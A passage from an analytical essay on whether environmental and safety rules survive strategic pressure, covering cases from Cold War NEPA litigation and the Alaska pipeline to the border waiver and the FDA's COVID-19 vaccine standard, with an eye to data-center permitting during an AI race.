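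The physical changes in the roads are more persuasive evidence. Builders put up almost no noise walls before the early 1970s but many afterwards. Later highways also had more elevated sections and less direct routes, though part of that difference came from the terrain. Interstate 696 near Detroit is an extreme example. The state built one part in the 1960s with little resistance. Another part would have divided a mostly Jewish community, whose residents fought it for decades, including in court. The state put that part below ground level, built three large plazas over it, added noise walls and footpaths, and hired a rabbi as a consultant. It opened in the 1980s at three times the cost of the earlier part.

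Richer residents might have demanded such features even without new laws. But Brooks and Liscow found that income had no statistically significant relationship with cost before 1970 and a strong one later, which suggests that something had made wealthier people's demands more effective. This finding fits poorly with the table, where the 31% for income depends on the relationship before 1970. Brooks and Liscow acknowledge that the two methods give different results, and they still describe the evidence for citizen voice as "suggestive" in the published version, *Infrastructure Costs* (2023).

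The data cannot isolate the effect of NEPA, because it became law at almost the same time as several other changes. Liscow (2025), in *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure*, calls the permitting system a "likely cause" of America's trouble with building. But on highways, he says only that the increase in cost "coincided with" NEPA, which is about as much as the evidence supports. It is also unclear whether the extra money was wasted, since additions such as noise walls are worth a great deal to the people behind them.

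### A security label without a race

Few officials in 1956 thought that the United States would lose to the Soviet Union if a highway opened two years late, so the program is a weak test of race pressure. It is a better test of whether a security label protects a project after the public has turned against the project. The label gave very little protection. San Francisco's supervisors ignored it, Congress included no exception for defense highways in section 4(f), and the Supreme Court applied that section to a defense highway as it would to any other road.

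The fast early building also helped create the friction that slowed later projects. State officials had expected to finish in about thirteen years and had not foreseen the opposition in the cities. Because residents could not change a route at a hearing, they turned to city councils, Congress and the courts. Pollution and a wider distrust of government also contributed to the new laws, but the highways gave people in many cities the same complaint at about the same time. Votes against data centers in 2026 are local in some of the same ways.

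Brooks and Liscow measured only costs, however, not delay. The system took more than forty years to finish instead of thirteen, but money and changes to the plan also contributed to that. Because the federal government paid 90% of the cost, a state could agree to expensive demands and pay little itself. A private developer has to pay for its own noise walls and may prefer to move to another county.

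The resistance also came late. States opened 54% of the system's miles in the 1960s, so most of the network was in use before the Overton Park ruling. If an AI race lasted only a few years, new resistance that took as long to develop would come after most of the construction was finished. But the laws that grew out of the highway era already apply to developers today.

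## 1970 to 2008: environmental law tested by oil shocks, nuclear weapons and border security

When President Nixon signed NEPA on 1 January 1970, opponents of federal projects gained a legal argument that Hanford's farmers and North Nashville's residents never had. The Cold War continued for two more decades, and after two oil shocks many politicians also came to believe that the country faced an energy emergency. This period is the closest historical test of whether modern permitting law holds under strategic pressure.

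### The Amchitka nuclear test

In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to explode a five-megaton warhead about 6,000 feet under Amchitka, an island off Alaska. The warhead was for the Spartan interceptor, part of a planned missile defense system called Safeguard. The commission had written an impact statement, as NEPA required. About four months before the test, eight environmental groups sued, arguing mainly that the statement was inadequate.

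The government first argued that Congress had settled the matter by voting money for the test. On 5 October the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that Congress had not repealed NEPA for the test. It also held that the environmental impact statement had to mention responsible scientists who disagreed with the commission. Government lawyers then claimed that judges could not even look at certain internal documents, and lost again. Hours before the hearing on that claim, the commission had scheduled the explosion for the following week.

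On 1 November the trial judge released some of the documents from a secret review that officials had run alongside the public one. *Project Cannikin and the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971), a commentary in the Environmental Law Reporter, argues that the public statement had significantly understated the likelihood of earthquakes, a tidal wave and a radiation leak into the ocean. One of the released memos came from Russell Train, who chaired the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees NEPA. The judge still found the statement adequate and added that courts could not stop a "presidential decision".

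Two days later, the D.C. Circuit decided *The Committee for Nuclear Responsibility, Inc. v. Seaborg* (1971). The appeals judges did not accept the trial judge's reasoning. They had serious doubts about the impact statement but could not resolve them by hurrying through several hundred pages of technical documents. Workers had probably already begun filling the shaft above the warhead, which made the warhead impractical to recover. The government said that stopping would delay the Spartan by at least a year and waste $118 million, and that it could endanger arms talks with the Soviet Union. The judges admitted that they could not assess the claims about security and foreign policy, but they refused the injunction largely because of those claims.

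The Supreme Court met on the morning of Saturday 6 November, a few hours before the explosion, and refused by four votes to three to intervene. It gave no reasons. Justice William Douglas, dissenting in *Committee for Nuclear Responsibility, Inc. v. Schlesinger* (1971), wrote that he would have granted the injunction so that the courts could hear the case first. The commission went ahead that afternoon, and the disaster opponents had feared did not happen.

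The Environmental Law Reporter's commentary is right that, as a matter of law, the litigation was not a loss for NEPA, since the government had to defend its environmental statement in court even for a nuclear test that the president had ordered. But the lawsuit did not delay the test. The commission controlled the schedule and the documents, so the judges saw the best evidence when it was nearly too late to use it.

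The Spartan missile looks less urgent in hindsight. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972, and the Army shut down Safeguard's only completed site in 1976, after a few months of full operation. Delaying the Spartan by a year would probably have done little harm, although supporters could answer that the program gave American negotiators something to trade.

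### How judges weighed defense against an injunction

In 1984 a federal judge stopped a Cold War project for a few months. The Navy wanted to send messages to submerged submarines using extremely low frequency radio waves, which need very long antennas. According to the Seventh Circuit's *State of Wis. v. Weinberger* (1984), the 1977 plan called for 2,400 miles of buried cable. President Carter postponed it the next year because of public opposition, inconvenience to landowners and cost. President Reagan revived a smaller version in 1981 as Project ELF, with 56 miles of antenna in Michigan and the 28 miles that already stood in Wisconsin.

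The Navy relied on its 1977 impact statement. Wisconsin and a Michigan county argued that newer research on the health effects of the radiation required a supplement, and the trial judge agreed. She stopped further work on the antennas and the installation of receivers in submarines. The Navy asked her to consider national security, but she refused because she believed Congress had already decided the order of priorities when it applied NEPA to the Defense Department along with every other agency, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of her ruling in *Wisconsin v. Weinberger* (1984).

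The appeals court lifted her injunction in June 1984 and explained why in August. It held that the new studies were not significant enough to require a supplement. It also held that she should have weighed the competing public interests before stopping the project, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary. Rosenbaum (1984), in *Wisconsin v. Weinberger*, counted three views among the judges on how much freedom a court has to let a NEPA violation continue. Their disagreement matters because a judge who may weigh security will usually hear about it from admirals and have little means of checking what they say.

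The Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008) made it harder still to stop a defense activity. The Navy planned 14 training exercises off southern California. Crews would use powerful sonar to find quiet diesel submarines, and environmental groups said the sonar injured whales and dolphins. The Navy had written only an environmental assessment, which concluded that the exercises would have no significant impact. An appeals court calculated from the Navy's own figures that the exercises would cause 564 physical injuries to marine mammals and 170,000 disturbances. The trial judge first banned the sonar and later allowed it under six restrictions.

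The Navy accepted four of the six restrictions, including a ban on sonar within 12 miles of the coast. It challenged the other two, which required crews to shut down the sonar when a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards and to reduce its power when sea conditions carried the sound unusually far.

Other environmental laws let officials exempt the Navy's exercises. The Deputy Secretary of Defense had already exempted them from the Marine Mammal Protection Act for two years, using a power that Congress had written into the act. After the injunction, President George W. Bush used a similar power to exempt them from a coastal protection law. NEPA contains no such power, so CEQ used its own emergency regulation to approve "alternative arrangements". The appeals court doubted that this was lawful, because the supposed emergency was a court order that the Navy should have foreseen.

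The Supreme Court did not decide that question or whether the Navy had violated NEPA. It held that even if the groups were right about the law, training mattered more than the possible harm to the animals. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that military interests "do not always trump other considerations", but he did not find this case close. He added that the groups were asking for an impact statement, so the training did not need to stop while the Navy wrote one.

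Lightbody objects that the ruling let the Navy finish its nearly complete exercises, which left nothing for the NEPA claim to affect. The objection is strong. The court's reasoning could defeat almost any request to halt a project under NEPA, and BAAJA now pushes judges toward a similar result for civilian construction.

The ruling also changed the general test for preliminary injunctions. Plaintiffs must now show that irreparable harm is likely, whereas some courts had required only that it be possible. Judges apply the same test to pipelines and housing, so the ruling in a defense case also made projects unrelated to defense harder to stop.

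### The Alaska pipelines

In 1968 oil companies found a huge oil field at Prudhoe Bay, on Alaska's north coast, and they wanted to build an 800-mile pipeline across federal land to the southern port of Valdez. In 1970 environmental groups won an injunction that blocked the construction permit until the Interior Department wrote an adequate impact statement, according to *Alaskan Oil Pipeline Now Up to Congress* (1973). In February 1973 the D.C. Circuit blocked the project again, because the companies needed a wider strip of land than a 1920 law allowed. Only Congress could change that limit, so the project's supporters had to ask for legislation, and some of them tried to end the NEPA lawsuits at the same time.

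Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska proposed an amendment to bar courts from reviewing the pipeline's permits. The Senate adopted it 49 to 48 on 17 July 1973. When opponents tried to reopen the question, the Senate tied, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in the pipeline's favor. Senator Henry Jackson, who managed the bill, had warned that the amendment would set "a dangerous precedent", according to *Alaskan Pipeline Right of Way II* (1973), a record of the vote by the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group. President Nixon took no position on the amendment and opposed a similar provision in the House.

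The Senate agreed to the exemption three months before the Arab oil embargo began in October, though fuel was already short in parts of the country. Nixon signed the law on 16 November, with the embargo in force. In the U.S. Code, the relevant paragraph is headed "National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 bypassed". The law directed officials to issue the permits without any further NEPA study and let them waive procedural requirements in other laws.

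Oil reached Valdez in the summer of 1977. The lawsuits had delayed the permits by more than three years, and the design improved during that time. The companies had first planned to bury most of the line, where hot oil would have thawed the frozen ground, but they built about half of it above the surface. Government geologists had also raised this problem, so the lawsuits were only part of the reason for the change.

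Congress tried to avoid a similar fight over Alaskan natural gas. *Transporting North Slope Gas to Market*, another Environmental Law Reporter commentary, describes the Alaska Natural Gas Transportation Act of 1976 as essentially "a one-time exception to existing law". The act replaced separate proceedings with a single process for comparing three rival pipelines. *The Selection of an Alaskan Natural Gas Pipeline* suggested the process might become a model for other urgent decisions, but questioned whether it left enough time for the careful study that NEPA was meant to ensure. Carter chose a route in 1977, but companies never built the Alaskan section, mainly because the gas would have cost too much to deliver.

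### Congress rejects an Energy Mobilization Board

The Iranian revolution caused a second oil shock in 1979. That July, Carter proposed an Energy Mobilization Board to speed up priority energy projects, which it would choose, by setting deadlines for the agencies that had to approve them. According to a bill summary on Voteview, a database of congressional votes, the board would have covered only certain nonnuclear projects.

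Members of Congress disagreed about which rules the board could set aside. A procedural waiver might excuse a refinery from a hearing, while a substantive waiver might excuse it from a pollution limit. Representative Morris Udall proposed an alternative House bill that allowed only procedural waivers. His bill also required the board to go to court to enforce its deadlines before it could take over another agency's decision, according to the League of Conservation Voters. But the final version, which negotiators from both chambers wrote in 1980, would have let the board override federal, state and local laws on health, safety and the environment, according to the League. The White House's *Energy Mobilization Board Legislation* praised the emerging agreement for combining lawsuits and cutting "procedural redtape".

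On 27 June 1980 the House voted 232 to 131 to send the bill back to the negotiators, which killed it. State and local governments and most conservatives had joined environmentalists against it. Some opponents feared constitutional challenges to the board would cause even more delay, and they wore buttons reading "Even More Bureaucracy". This account of their motives comes from the League of Conservation Voters, which campaigned against the bill.

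The vote is the best evidence from these decades that permitting laws can hold under pressure, because the oil shock was real and the president lobbied hard for the board. But the board threatened state and local power everywhere at once, so it had far more opponents than a single pipeline would have had. Congress could also respond to the shock by funding new fuel supplies, and in the same week Carter signed a law that committed billions of dollars to making synthetic fuel from coal and shale. Oil prices fell in the 1980s and most of the synthetic fuel plants were never finished, so much of what the board might have sped up would have lost money.

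### The MX shelters in Nevada and Utah

By the late 1970s American officials feared that Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy American missiles in their silos. In 1979 Carter approved a plan to move 200 new MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah, so that Soviet planners would not know which shelters to attack. Reagan canceled the plan on 2 October 1981.

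Environmental review contributed to the plan's cancellation, but its role is easy to exaggerate. The Air Force published a draft impact statement in December 1980, a month after Carter lost the election. It gave ranchers, Native American groups and state officials details of the land, water and labor the project would need, and a formal chance to object. The review also took time, so Carter left office before construction could begin. But no court stopped the plan, and Reagan did not base his decision to cancel it on the statement's findings.

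Reagan had stronger reasons. Nevada and Utah had voted for him by large margins, and Senator Paul Laxalt of Nevada was one of his closest friends. In May 1981 the leaders of the Mormon Church, to which most people in Utah belonged, opposed the plan. It would have cost tens of billions of dollars. Reagan also argued that the Soviet Union could build more warheads to attack the additional shelters. Environmental review probably gave the plan's critics more time and better information, but the plan might well have failed without the review.

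The Air Force later put 50 MX missiles in existing silos in Wyoming. Opponents sued over that plan as well. In *Lamm v. Weinberger* (1987), a federal appeals court held that NEPA has "no national defense exception", according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary. But Congress had already authorized the deployment, so the Air Force had to study only the choices still open to it.

### The border waiver

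The broadest exemption came in 2005. A 1996 law already allowed waivers of NEPA and the Endangered Species Act for barriers along the Mexican border. In 2004 a California state commission objected to the last few miles of a fence near San Diego. Congress responded with the REAL ID Act, which it attached to a military spending bill. The act let the Secretary of Homeland Security waive "all legal requirements" that, in his sole judgment, stood in the way of building border barriers quickly.

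In October 2007 a federal judge temporarily halted fence construction in a conservation area on Arizona's San Pedro River, finding that the government had probably not studied the environmental effects properly. About two weeks later Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff waived NEPA and more than a dozen other laws there, and construction resumed. In April 2008 he waived more than 30 laws for about 470 miles of the border. Environmental groups argued that Congress could not give one official so much power, but the Supreme Court declined to hear their case.

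Fear of terrorism after September 2001 helped supporters pass the law, though concern about illegal immigration was at least as important. The United States was not racing a rival country to build a border fence, but the waiver still shows how few legal obstacles remain once Congress allows an official to remove them. Owners of private land could still claim compensation, as at Hanford, and some of these disputes in Texas lasted for years.

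### The cases compared

| Case | Comparable friction? | Belief in a race? | What gave way, and who decided | What held | Did the exception end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amchitka test, 1971 | NEPA | Yes, with the Soviet Union | Courts refused to delay one test | NEPA still covered nuclear tests | Yes, after one test |
| Alaska oil pipeline, 1973 | NEPA and a land law | No, an energy shortage | Congress ended NEPA suits over one project | NEPA for other pipelines | No, the pipeline still operates under it |
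| Energy Mobilization Board, 1980 | Federal, state and local law | No, an energy shortage | Nothing, because the House rejected the bill | All the existing rules | There was none |
| MX shelters, 1981 | NEPA and land law | Yes, with the Soviet Union | Nothing, because Reagan canceled the plan | The review continued until then | There was none |
| Project ELF, 1984 | NEPA | Yes, with the Soviet Union | An appeals court lifted an injunction | The Navy still had to follow NEPA | The Navy used the antennas until 2004 |
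| Border barriers, 2005 | Dozens of laws | No, fear of terrorism and illegal immigration | Congress let one official waive almost any law | Constitutional rights | No |
| Navy sonar, 2008 | NEPA, wildlife and coastal law | Partly, fear of foreign submarines | The Supreme Court lifted two restrictions, and officials granted exemptions | Four restrictions | The wildlife exemption lasted two years, but the stricter test for injunctions remains |

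Targeted exemptions were more common than general suspension. Congress exempted two Alaskan pipelines and a class of border barriers from ordinary procedure, and officials exempted one set of naval exercises from two wildlife and coastal laws. Nobody suspended NEPA nationwide, and the House rejected the proposal that came closest. Targeted exemptions may have been more common because a senator can vote to exempt one distant pipeline without weakening any rule that protects his own voters. But they can still be very large. The border waiver covers only one kind of construction, yet it applies to hundreds of miles and has no end date.

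These cases do not show how often permitting laws yield under pressure, because they are all famous. Many military bases and power plants went through NEPA review without a national fight, and some sponsors must have changed or dropped a project before anyone sued. Those cases rarely produce a statute or a Supreme Court opinion. A writer can also choose examples to fit a theory. Epstein, Ho and colleagues (2005) point out in *The Supreme Court During Crisis* that people who think courts stand up to presidents in wartime always cite the steel seizure case, while those who disagree tend not to count the Korean War as a crisis.

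### What happens to Supreme Court decisions in wartime

Epstein, Ho and their co-authors, Gary King and Jeffrey Segal, tried to avoid this problem by collecting all 3,344 Supreme Court decisions on civil rights and liberties from the 1941 to 2001 terms. They recorded whether the person claiming a violation had won each case. The Court decided 23% of the cases during a war. The researchers then matched wartime cases with peacetime cases that were similar in such ways as how liberal the justices were, how the lower court had ruled and how important the case was. If the matching accounted for everything else that mattered, any remaining difference in the results should come from the war.

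In cases unrelated to the war, people claiming a violation were about ten percentage points less likely to win in wartime, a large drop given that they won about half the time on average. But in cases that arose from a war, such as disputes over the draft or military seizures of property, whether the war was still going on made no detectable difference. *The Effect of War on the Supreme Court*, the researchers' summary of their study, suggests this may be because the justices in these cases stop balancing security against liberty and instead ask whether Congress authorized what the government did.

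The second result is weaker than the first because only 62 cases arose directly from a war, and a real effect could be hard to see in so few. None of this research concerned permits. A NEPA plaintiff usually claims that an agency ignored a statute, not that the government violated someone's rights.

*Voting For The President* (Howell and Ahmed, 2012) is more relevant to permitting law. It covers Supreme Court cases from 1933 to 2007 that involved the federal government, and focuses on those that directly concerned the president. Howell and Ahmed found that justices were about 15 percentage points more likely to side with the government during major wars in disputes about statutes, but found no effect in disputes about the Constitution. This suggests that NEPA, which is a statute, would be vulnerable in a war.

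But most permitting cases end in lower courts. Howell and Ahmed also describe a 2006 study by Tom Clark, which found that federal appeals judges were more likely to rule against the government in wartime. Any shift in how courts rule may also be brief. Levey (2013) found that the Supreme Court became more conservative on civil liberties and criminal appeals after the September 2001 attacks, but only for two terms.

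These studies cover wars, but leaders can believe they are in a technological race during peacetime. The research therefore gives some reason to expect judges to defer more if an AI race turned into a military crisis, and much less reason to expect it before then.

### Deference, expiry dates and the ratchet

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), a book mainly about terrorism and civil liberties, that courts should defer to the executive in emergencies. In their view, every government trades security against liberty, and an emergency changes the best balance between them. They say presidents have more information than judges and can act faster and in secret, so judges who intervene are likely to make the balance worse. They also doubt that frightened officials make systematically bad decisions, and they think Congress and the courts usually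 recover their power when the danger passes.

The Amchitka case gives them some support. The appeals judges said they could not assess the security claims, and the president's advisers had seen both the secret review and the public one. On this view, NEPA added little to the decision because the people making it already knew the risks. But the government also kept the more critical review from the public and used its control of the schedule to limit what judges could do. Deference is harder to defend when judges lack information because of the government's own actions.

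Bruce Ackerman, another law professor, accepts that presidents need emergency powers but wants them to expire quickly. His article *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) proposes letting a president act alone for a week or two after a major terrorist attack. A majority in Congress could then extend the emergency for about two months. Further extensions would need majorities of 60%, then 70%, and 80% from then on. A minority in Congress could therefore end the emergency even if the president and most members wanted to continue it.

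Ackerman designed this mainly for detaining suspects, and it fits construction less well. The government can release a prisoner when an emergency ends, but it is unlikely to tear up a finished pipeline. Officials might also hurry to approve as many projects as possible before the deadline. An expiry date on permitting powers would need a second rule for projects already under way. Still, Ackerman's voting rule would almost certainly have ended the border waiver, since Congress never came close to 80% agreement on border barriers.

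The economic historian Robert Higgs argues in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that emergency powers outlast emergencies. Government grows in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not back to its earlier size, partly because people get used to the new powers. Posner and Vermeule reject this "ratchet effect" as a general rule, and these cases give some support to both sides.

The border waiver fits Higgs's theory best. The Trump administration used it in 2017, the Biden administration used it in 2023 despite having criticized the border wall, and the second Trump administration used it again in 2025. The Amchitka test fits badly, because the government won no lasting power to ignore NEPA and the D.C. Circuit strengthened the rules for the next impact statement. Congress never created the Energy Mobilization Board, so there was no new power that could have lasted.

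The Alaska pipeline is an intermediate case. Its exemption applied to one project and gave officials no power over others. But Congress also limited lawsuits over the pipeline to a few kinds of claim, including constitutional ones, set short deadlines, and allowed appeals only to the Supreme Court, according to the U.S. Code. Thirty-two years later, it placed very similar limits on lawsuits over the border waiver. Jackson's warning about a precedent had been reasonable, and it eventually came true.

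## 2020: Operation Warp Speed and the safety checks that stayed

Operation Warp Speed was the federal program that helped drug companies develop and manufacture COVID-19 vaccines. The Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced it on 15 May 2020, when the virus had killed more than 80,000 Americans. They wanted 300 million doses, the first by January 2021, although a new vaccine usually took about ten years to develop.

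In the Cold War cases, judges and members of Congress mostly decided whether the law would delay a project. In 2020 that decision belonged to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the part of HHS that judges whether a vaccine is safe and effective enough to use. Operation Warp Speed removed many causes of delay, but companies still had to run large trials, and the FDA kept a safety standard that the president had publicly attacked.

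### How the program saved time

A company normally tests a vaccine on people in three phases. Phase 1 checks its safety in fewer than 100 volunteers, phase 2 involves up to a few hundred, and phase 3 usually compares the vaccine with a placebo in thousands. Companies tend to wait for the results of one phase before they pay for the next, and put off large-scale manufacturing until they expect approval. These pauses protect the company's money as well as the volunteers.

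The government took over much of the financial risk. According to *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, it agreed to pay Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses once the company had a working vaccine, and the program's vaccine orders totaled $29.2 billion. Some other companies also received money for research and trials. With buyers waiting, companies manufactured vaccine they would have had to throw away if the trials failed. Some of this money bought nothing Americans could use, because AstraZeneca, which was promised up to $1.2 billion, never won authorization in the United States.

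The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, helped vaccine companies get scarce supplies by letting federal agencies give contracts priority ratings like those Groves had fought for. By December 2020 officials had rated 18 supply contracts for the companies, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The ratings also hurt some patients who needed other drugs. Horizon Therapeutics ran short of a drug for thyroid eye disease because the factory that filled its vials had to put vaccine orders first.

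The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, or PREP Act, protected companies from lawsuits. Alex Azar, the Secretary of HHS, issued a declaration under the act that took effect on 4 February 2020. People injured by a covered vaccine generally could not sue the manufacturer unless willful misconduct had caused a death or serious injury. They could apply to a federal compensation fund instead, but usually had to do so within a year.

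Emergency use authorization let the FDA allow a vaccine before it qualified for a full license. Congress created this power in 2004, and Azar made it available for COVID-19 drugs and vaccines on 27 March 2020. The legal test is fairly easy to meet. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) explains that the agency must find it reasonable to believe that a product "may be effective" and that its benefits outweigh its risks. There must also be no adequate approved alternative.

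### From launch to first authorization

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2020 | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine, 63 days after scientists settled its design |
| 15 May | The government announces Operation Warp Speed |
| Late July | Moderna and Pfizer begin phase 3 trials, each planned for about 30,000 people |
| September | Pfizer expands its trial to 44,000 people |
| 6 October | The FDA publishes its safety standard for emergency authorization |
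| 9 November | Pfizer announces that its vaccine works |
| 20 November | Pfizer applies for authorization |
| 10 December | The FDA's outside advisers discuss Pfizer's data in public |
| 11 December | The FDA authorizes Pfizer's vaccine |
| 14 December | Vaccination begins outside the trials |
| 18 December | The FDA authorizes Moderna's vaccine |

The first authorization came just under seven months after the launch. The Pfizer and Moderna trials both found the vaccines to be about 95% effective. The government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Vaccines*. Manufacturing went less well than the trials. By the end of January 2021, the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they had agreed to supply by the end of March.

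### Money, parallel work and relaxed law

Officials at one company told GAO that they spent three weeks reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, when they might normally spend six months. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before finishing phase 1. At least half had begun human trials before completing certain animal studies, and some relied on earlier data from vaccines built with the same technology. The FDA could allow all this under existing law, and some overlap between phases was already common.

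Relaxing the legal requirements saved time too. An application for a full license typically includes at least six months of safety data on everyone in the trial, while the FDA accepted about two months for an emergency authorization. The agency did not license Pfizer's vaccine until 23 August 2021, more than eight months after authorizing it. That gap is probably an upper limit on the time saved, since Pfizer and the FDA would have hurried more if nobody could use the vaccine before then. The effect of the PREP Act is harder to measure. But in the swine flu scare of 1976, insurers refused to cover vaccine makers until Congress protected them from lawsuits, so some companies might have refused to supply a COVID-19 vaccine without similar protection.

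Even eight months is a small part of the usual ten years. Money, parallel work, and decades of earlier research explain more of the speed. So does the spread of the virus, which let the trials quickly record enough infections to compare the groups. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* argues that the pandemic showed regulatory timelines to be choices that governments can change. That is partly right, but the article also credits most of the gain to organization and guaranteed demand, which a government can provide without weakening a safety rule.

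The United States also turned down a much larger shortcut. In March 2020 three researchers, Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith, proposed replacing phase 3 with a trial that deliberately exposed vaccinated volunteers to the virus. They thought this could save months and thousands of lives, according to *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*. The companies ran ordinary phase 3 trials instead.

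### The dispute over two months of follow-up

The FDA had already yielded to pressure on treatments. In March 2020 it authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted, then withdrew the authorization in June. On 23 August, the day before the Republican convention, it authorized blood plasma from recovered patients. The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, told reporters the plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 sick people. The 35% figure was actually the relative difference in death rates between patients who received plasma rich in antibodies and those who received weaker plasma. Hahn apologized the next day.

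Hahn's staff had spent the summer telling vaccine makers what safety data they would need. They wanted at least half the participants to have been observed for at least two months after their last dose. According to the FDA, most side effects appear within about six weeks of vaccination. The agency also wanted to see at least five severe cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group, to help check whether the vaccine made the disease worse.

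On 8 September the chief executives of nine vaccine companies publicly promised to apply for approval or emergency authorization only after a phase 3 trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective (Dyer, *Covid-19*). Hours later, AstraZeneca paused a trial for safety reasons (Law360, *Big Pharma CEOs Vow No Shortcuts On COVID-19 Vaccine*, 2020).

The FDA sent its formal guidance to HHS and the White House that month. By then it was clear that two months of follow-up would probably push authorization past the presidential election on 3 November. The fullest account of what happened next comes from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, which interviewed Hahn and obtained officials' messages. Democrats led the subcommittee, and Hahn had his own reputation to protect.

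Hahn told the subcommittee that White House officials, including the chief of staff, Mark Meadows, objected to the two-month period and wanted changes. He refused because he thought that the guidance should remain a scientific document, that reporters would find out about any change, and that people would then trust the vaccine less. On 23 September Meadows reportedly told him the White House would not approve the guidance. That evening Trump called the guidance "a political move" and told reporters the White House might not approve it.

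On 29 September Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine center, suggested deciding by the end of the day whether to give up on the guidance. Later that day he circulated a draft briefing paper for the agency's outside advisers, who were due to meet in October. An appendix listed the advice the FDA had already given companies, including the two-month period in the same words as the blocked guidance. The FDA published the paper on 6 October. Hahn had told the White House it was coming but had not asked permission. The White House then approved the guidance, and the FDA issued it within hours.

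Two unnamed administration officials denied that anyone had blocked the guidance and called the delay normal review, according to KUNC's *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020). Their denial is hard to believe, because an FDA official called the document "the guidance we couldn't get out" in a text message on 6 October, and Trump attacked it the same day as "another political hit job".

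The rule may have delayed the first vaccine by less than two weeks. By 9 November, Pfizer had evidence that its vaccine worked, and it applied for authorization on 20 November, once it had enough follow-up. The delay could have been longer if Pfizer would otherwise have analyzed its data sooner. Even two weeks mattered, because more than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of Covid-19 by early December. But doses were so scarce at first that an earlier start would have protected relatively few people.

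On 11 December, Trump demanded on Twitter that Hahn release the vaccines at once, and according to news reports, Meadows threatened Hahn's job if the FDA did not authorize Pfizer's vaccine that day. The FDA authorized it that evening. But Hahn had told Meadows the night before that the agency would go ahead, so the threat probably sped up the authorization by only a few hours.

### Russia's approval of Sputnik V

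Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020, after testing it on 76 people and before starting a phase 3 trial. President Vladimir Putin announced the approval. The vaccine was named after the satellite with which the Soviet Union beat the United States into space in 1957. China also gave unproven vaccines to soldiers and some workers that summer.

American officials did not treat Russia's vaccine approval as a reason to hurry. Azar said the point was to have a safe and effective vaccine, not to be first. If Trump's advisers had thought the approval gave Russia a decisive advantage, the FDA might have found its standard much harder to defend.

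Russia gained very little from approving early. It still had to manufacture the doses, so it began mass vaccination on 5 December, only nine days before the United States. The vaccine seems to have worked. In February 2021 its developers reported that it was about 92% effective, though other scientists questioned their data. But by the end of June 2021 only about one Russian in six had received a dose, compared with more than half of Americans. The early approval cannot explain the whole difference, because many Russians already distrusted their government and production problems also slowed the campaign, but it probably made the distrust worse.

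### Why the standard held, and whether permits have similar support

The FDA's guidance recommended two months of follow-up but did not legally bind companies or the agency itself, and the emergency law requires no particular length of follow-up. The law also gives the power to authorize vaccines to the Secretary of HHS. That power had been delegated to the FDA, but Alex Azar, the Secretary at the time, could have tried to take it back. Strong law alone therefore does not explain why the two-month check stayed.

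Drug law still constrained officials because Congress had written an emergency procedure in advance. The procedure let them move faster without suspending the law, but it still required someone to review the evidence and sign a decision. Environmental law has a few such procedures, including the "alternative arrangements" that the White House used for the Navy's sonar exercises. But these usually change how an agency conducts its review, and NEPA contains no veto, so a project does not have to pass a test like the FDA's.

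The FDA's expert staff turned the law's loose test into a demanding one. Months before the White House saw the formal guidance, they had told companies about the two-month period, and they later found a way to publish the guidance. But expertise alone was not enough. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis also found that political appointees had altered guidance from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on subjects such as testing and restaurants. The CDC had experts too, but it was giving general advice, and no company needed its approval to sell a product. Permitting agencies employ biologists and engineers who could resist pressure as the FDA's staff did, but elected politicians decide many local land-use questions.

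The companies' support was probably the FDA's greatest advantage, because the White House could hardly authorize a vaccine whose manufacturer refused to apply. The PREP Act protected manufacturers from most lawsuits, but a dangerous vaccine could still have ruined their reputations and reduced sales of their other products. FDA approval is also valuable to them because doctors and patients rely on it. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Industry backs clear FDA standards for COVID vaccine authorization* (2020) reports that the industry supported clear standards even though the review made a vaccine unlikely before mid-November.

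Data-center developers have much less reason to defend permitting rules. A careful study of a gas plant's pollution does nothing for the customers who rent the computers, because it is the neighbors who breathe the air. Lenders may want permits that a court is unlikely to cancel, which gives developers some reason to follow the rules. But a law that makes permits harder to challenge would satisfy lenders equally well.

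Public trust protected the standard because people could refuse the vaccine. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who would probably or definitely take one fell from 72% in May 2020 to 51% in September. In October the FDA (2020) reported that its outside advisers broadly agreed it should accept nothing weaker than the new standard, and that some doubted two months of follow-up was enough. In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, Krause and Gruber (2020), both senior FDA vaccine officials, argued that confidence in a vaccine would depend partly on how long researchers had followed the participants. A president who wanted Americans vaccinated therefore had a practical reason to keep the rule, even if he disliked it.

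A data center works even if its neighbors don't trust the review. The nearest equivalent to a patient refusing a vaccine is a community withholding consent, which it can do only while local governments keep their power over land.

### A virus as the rival

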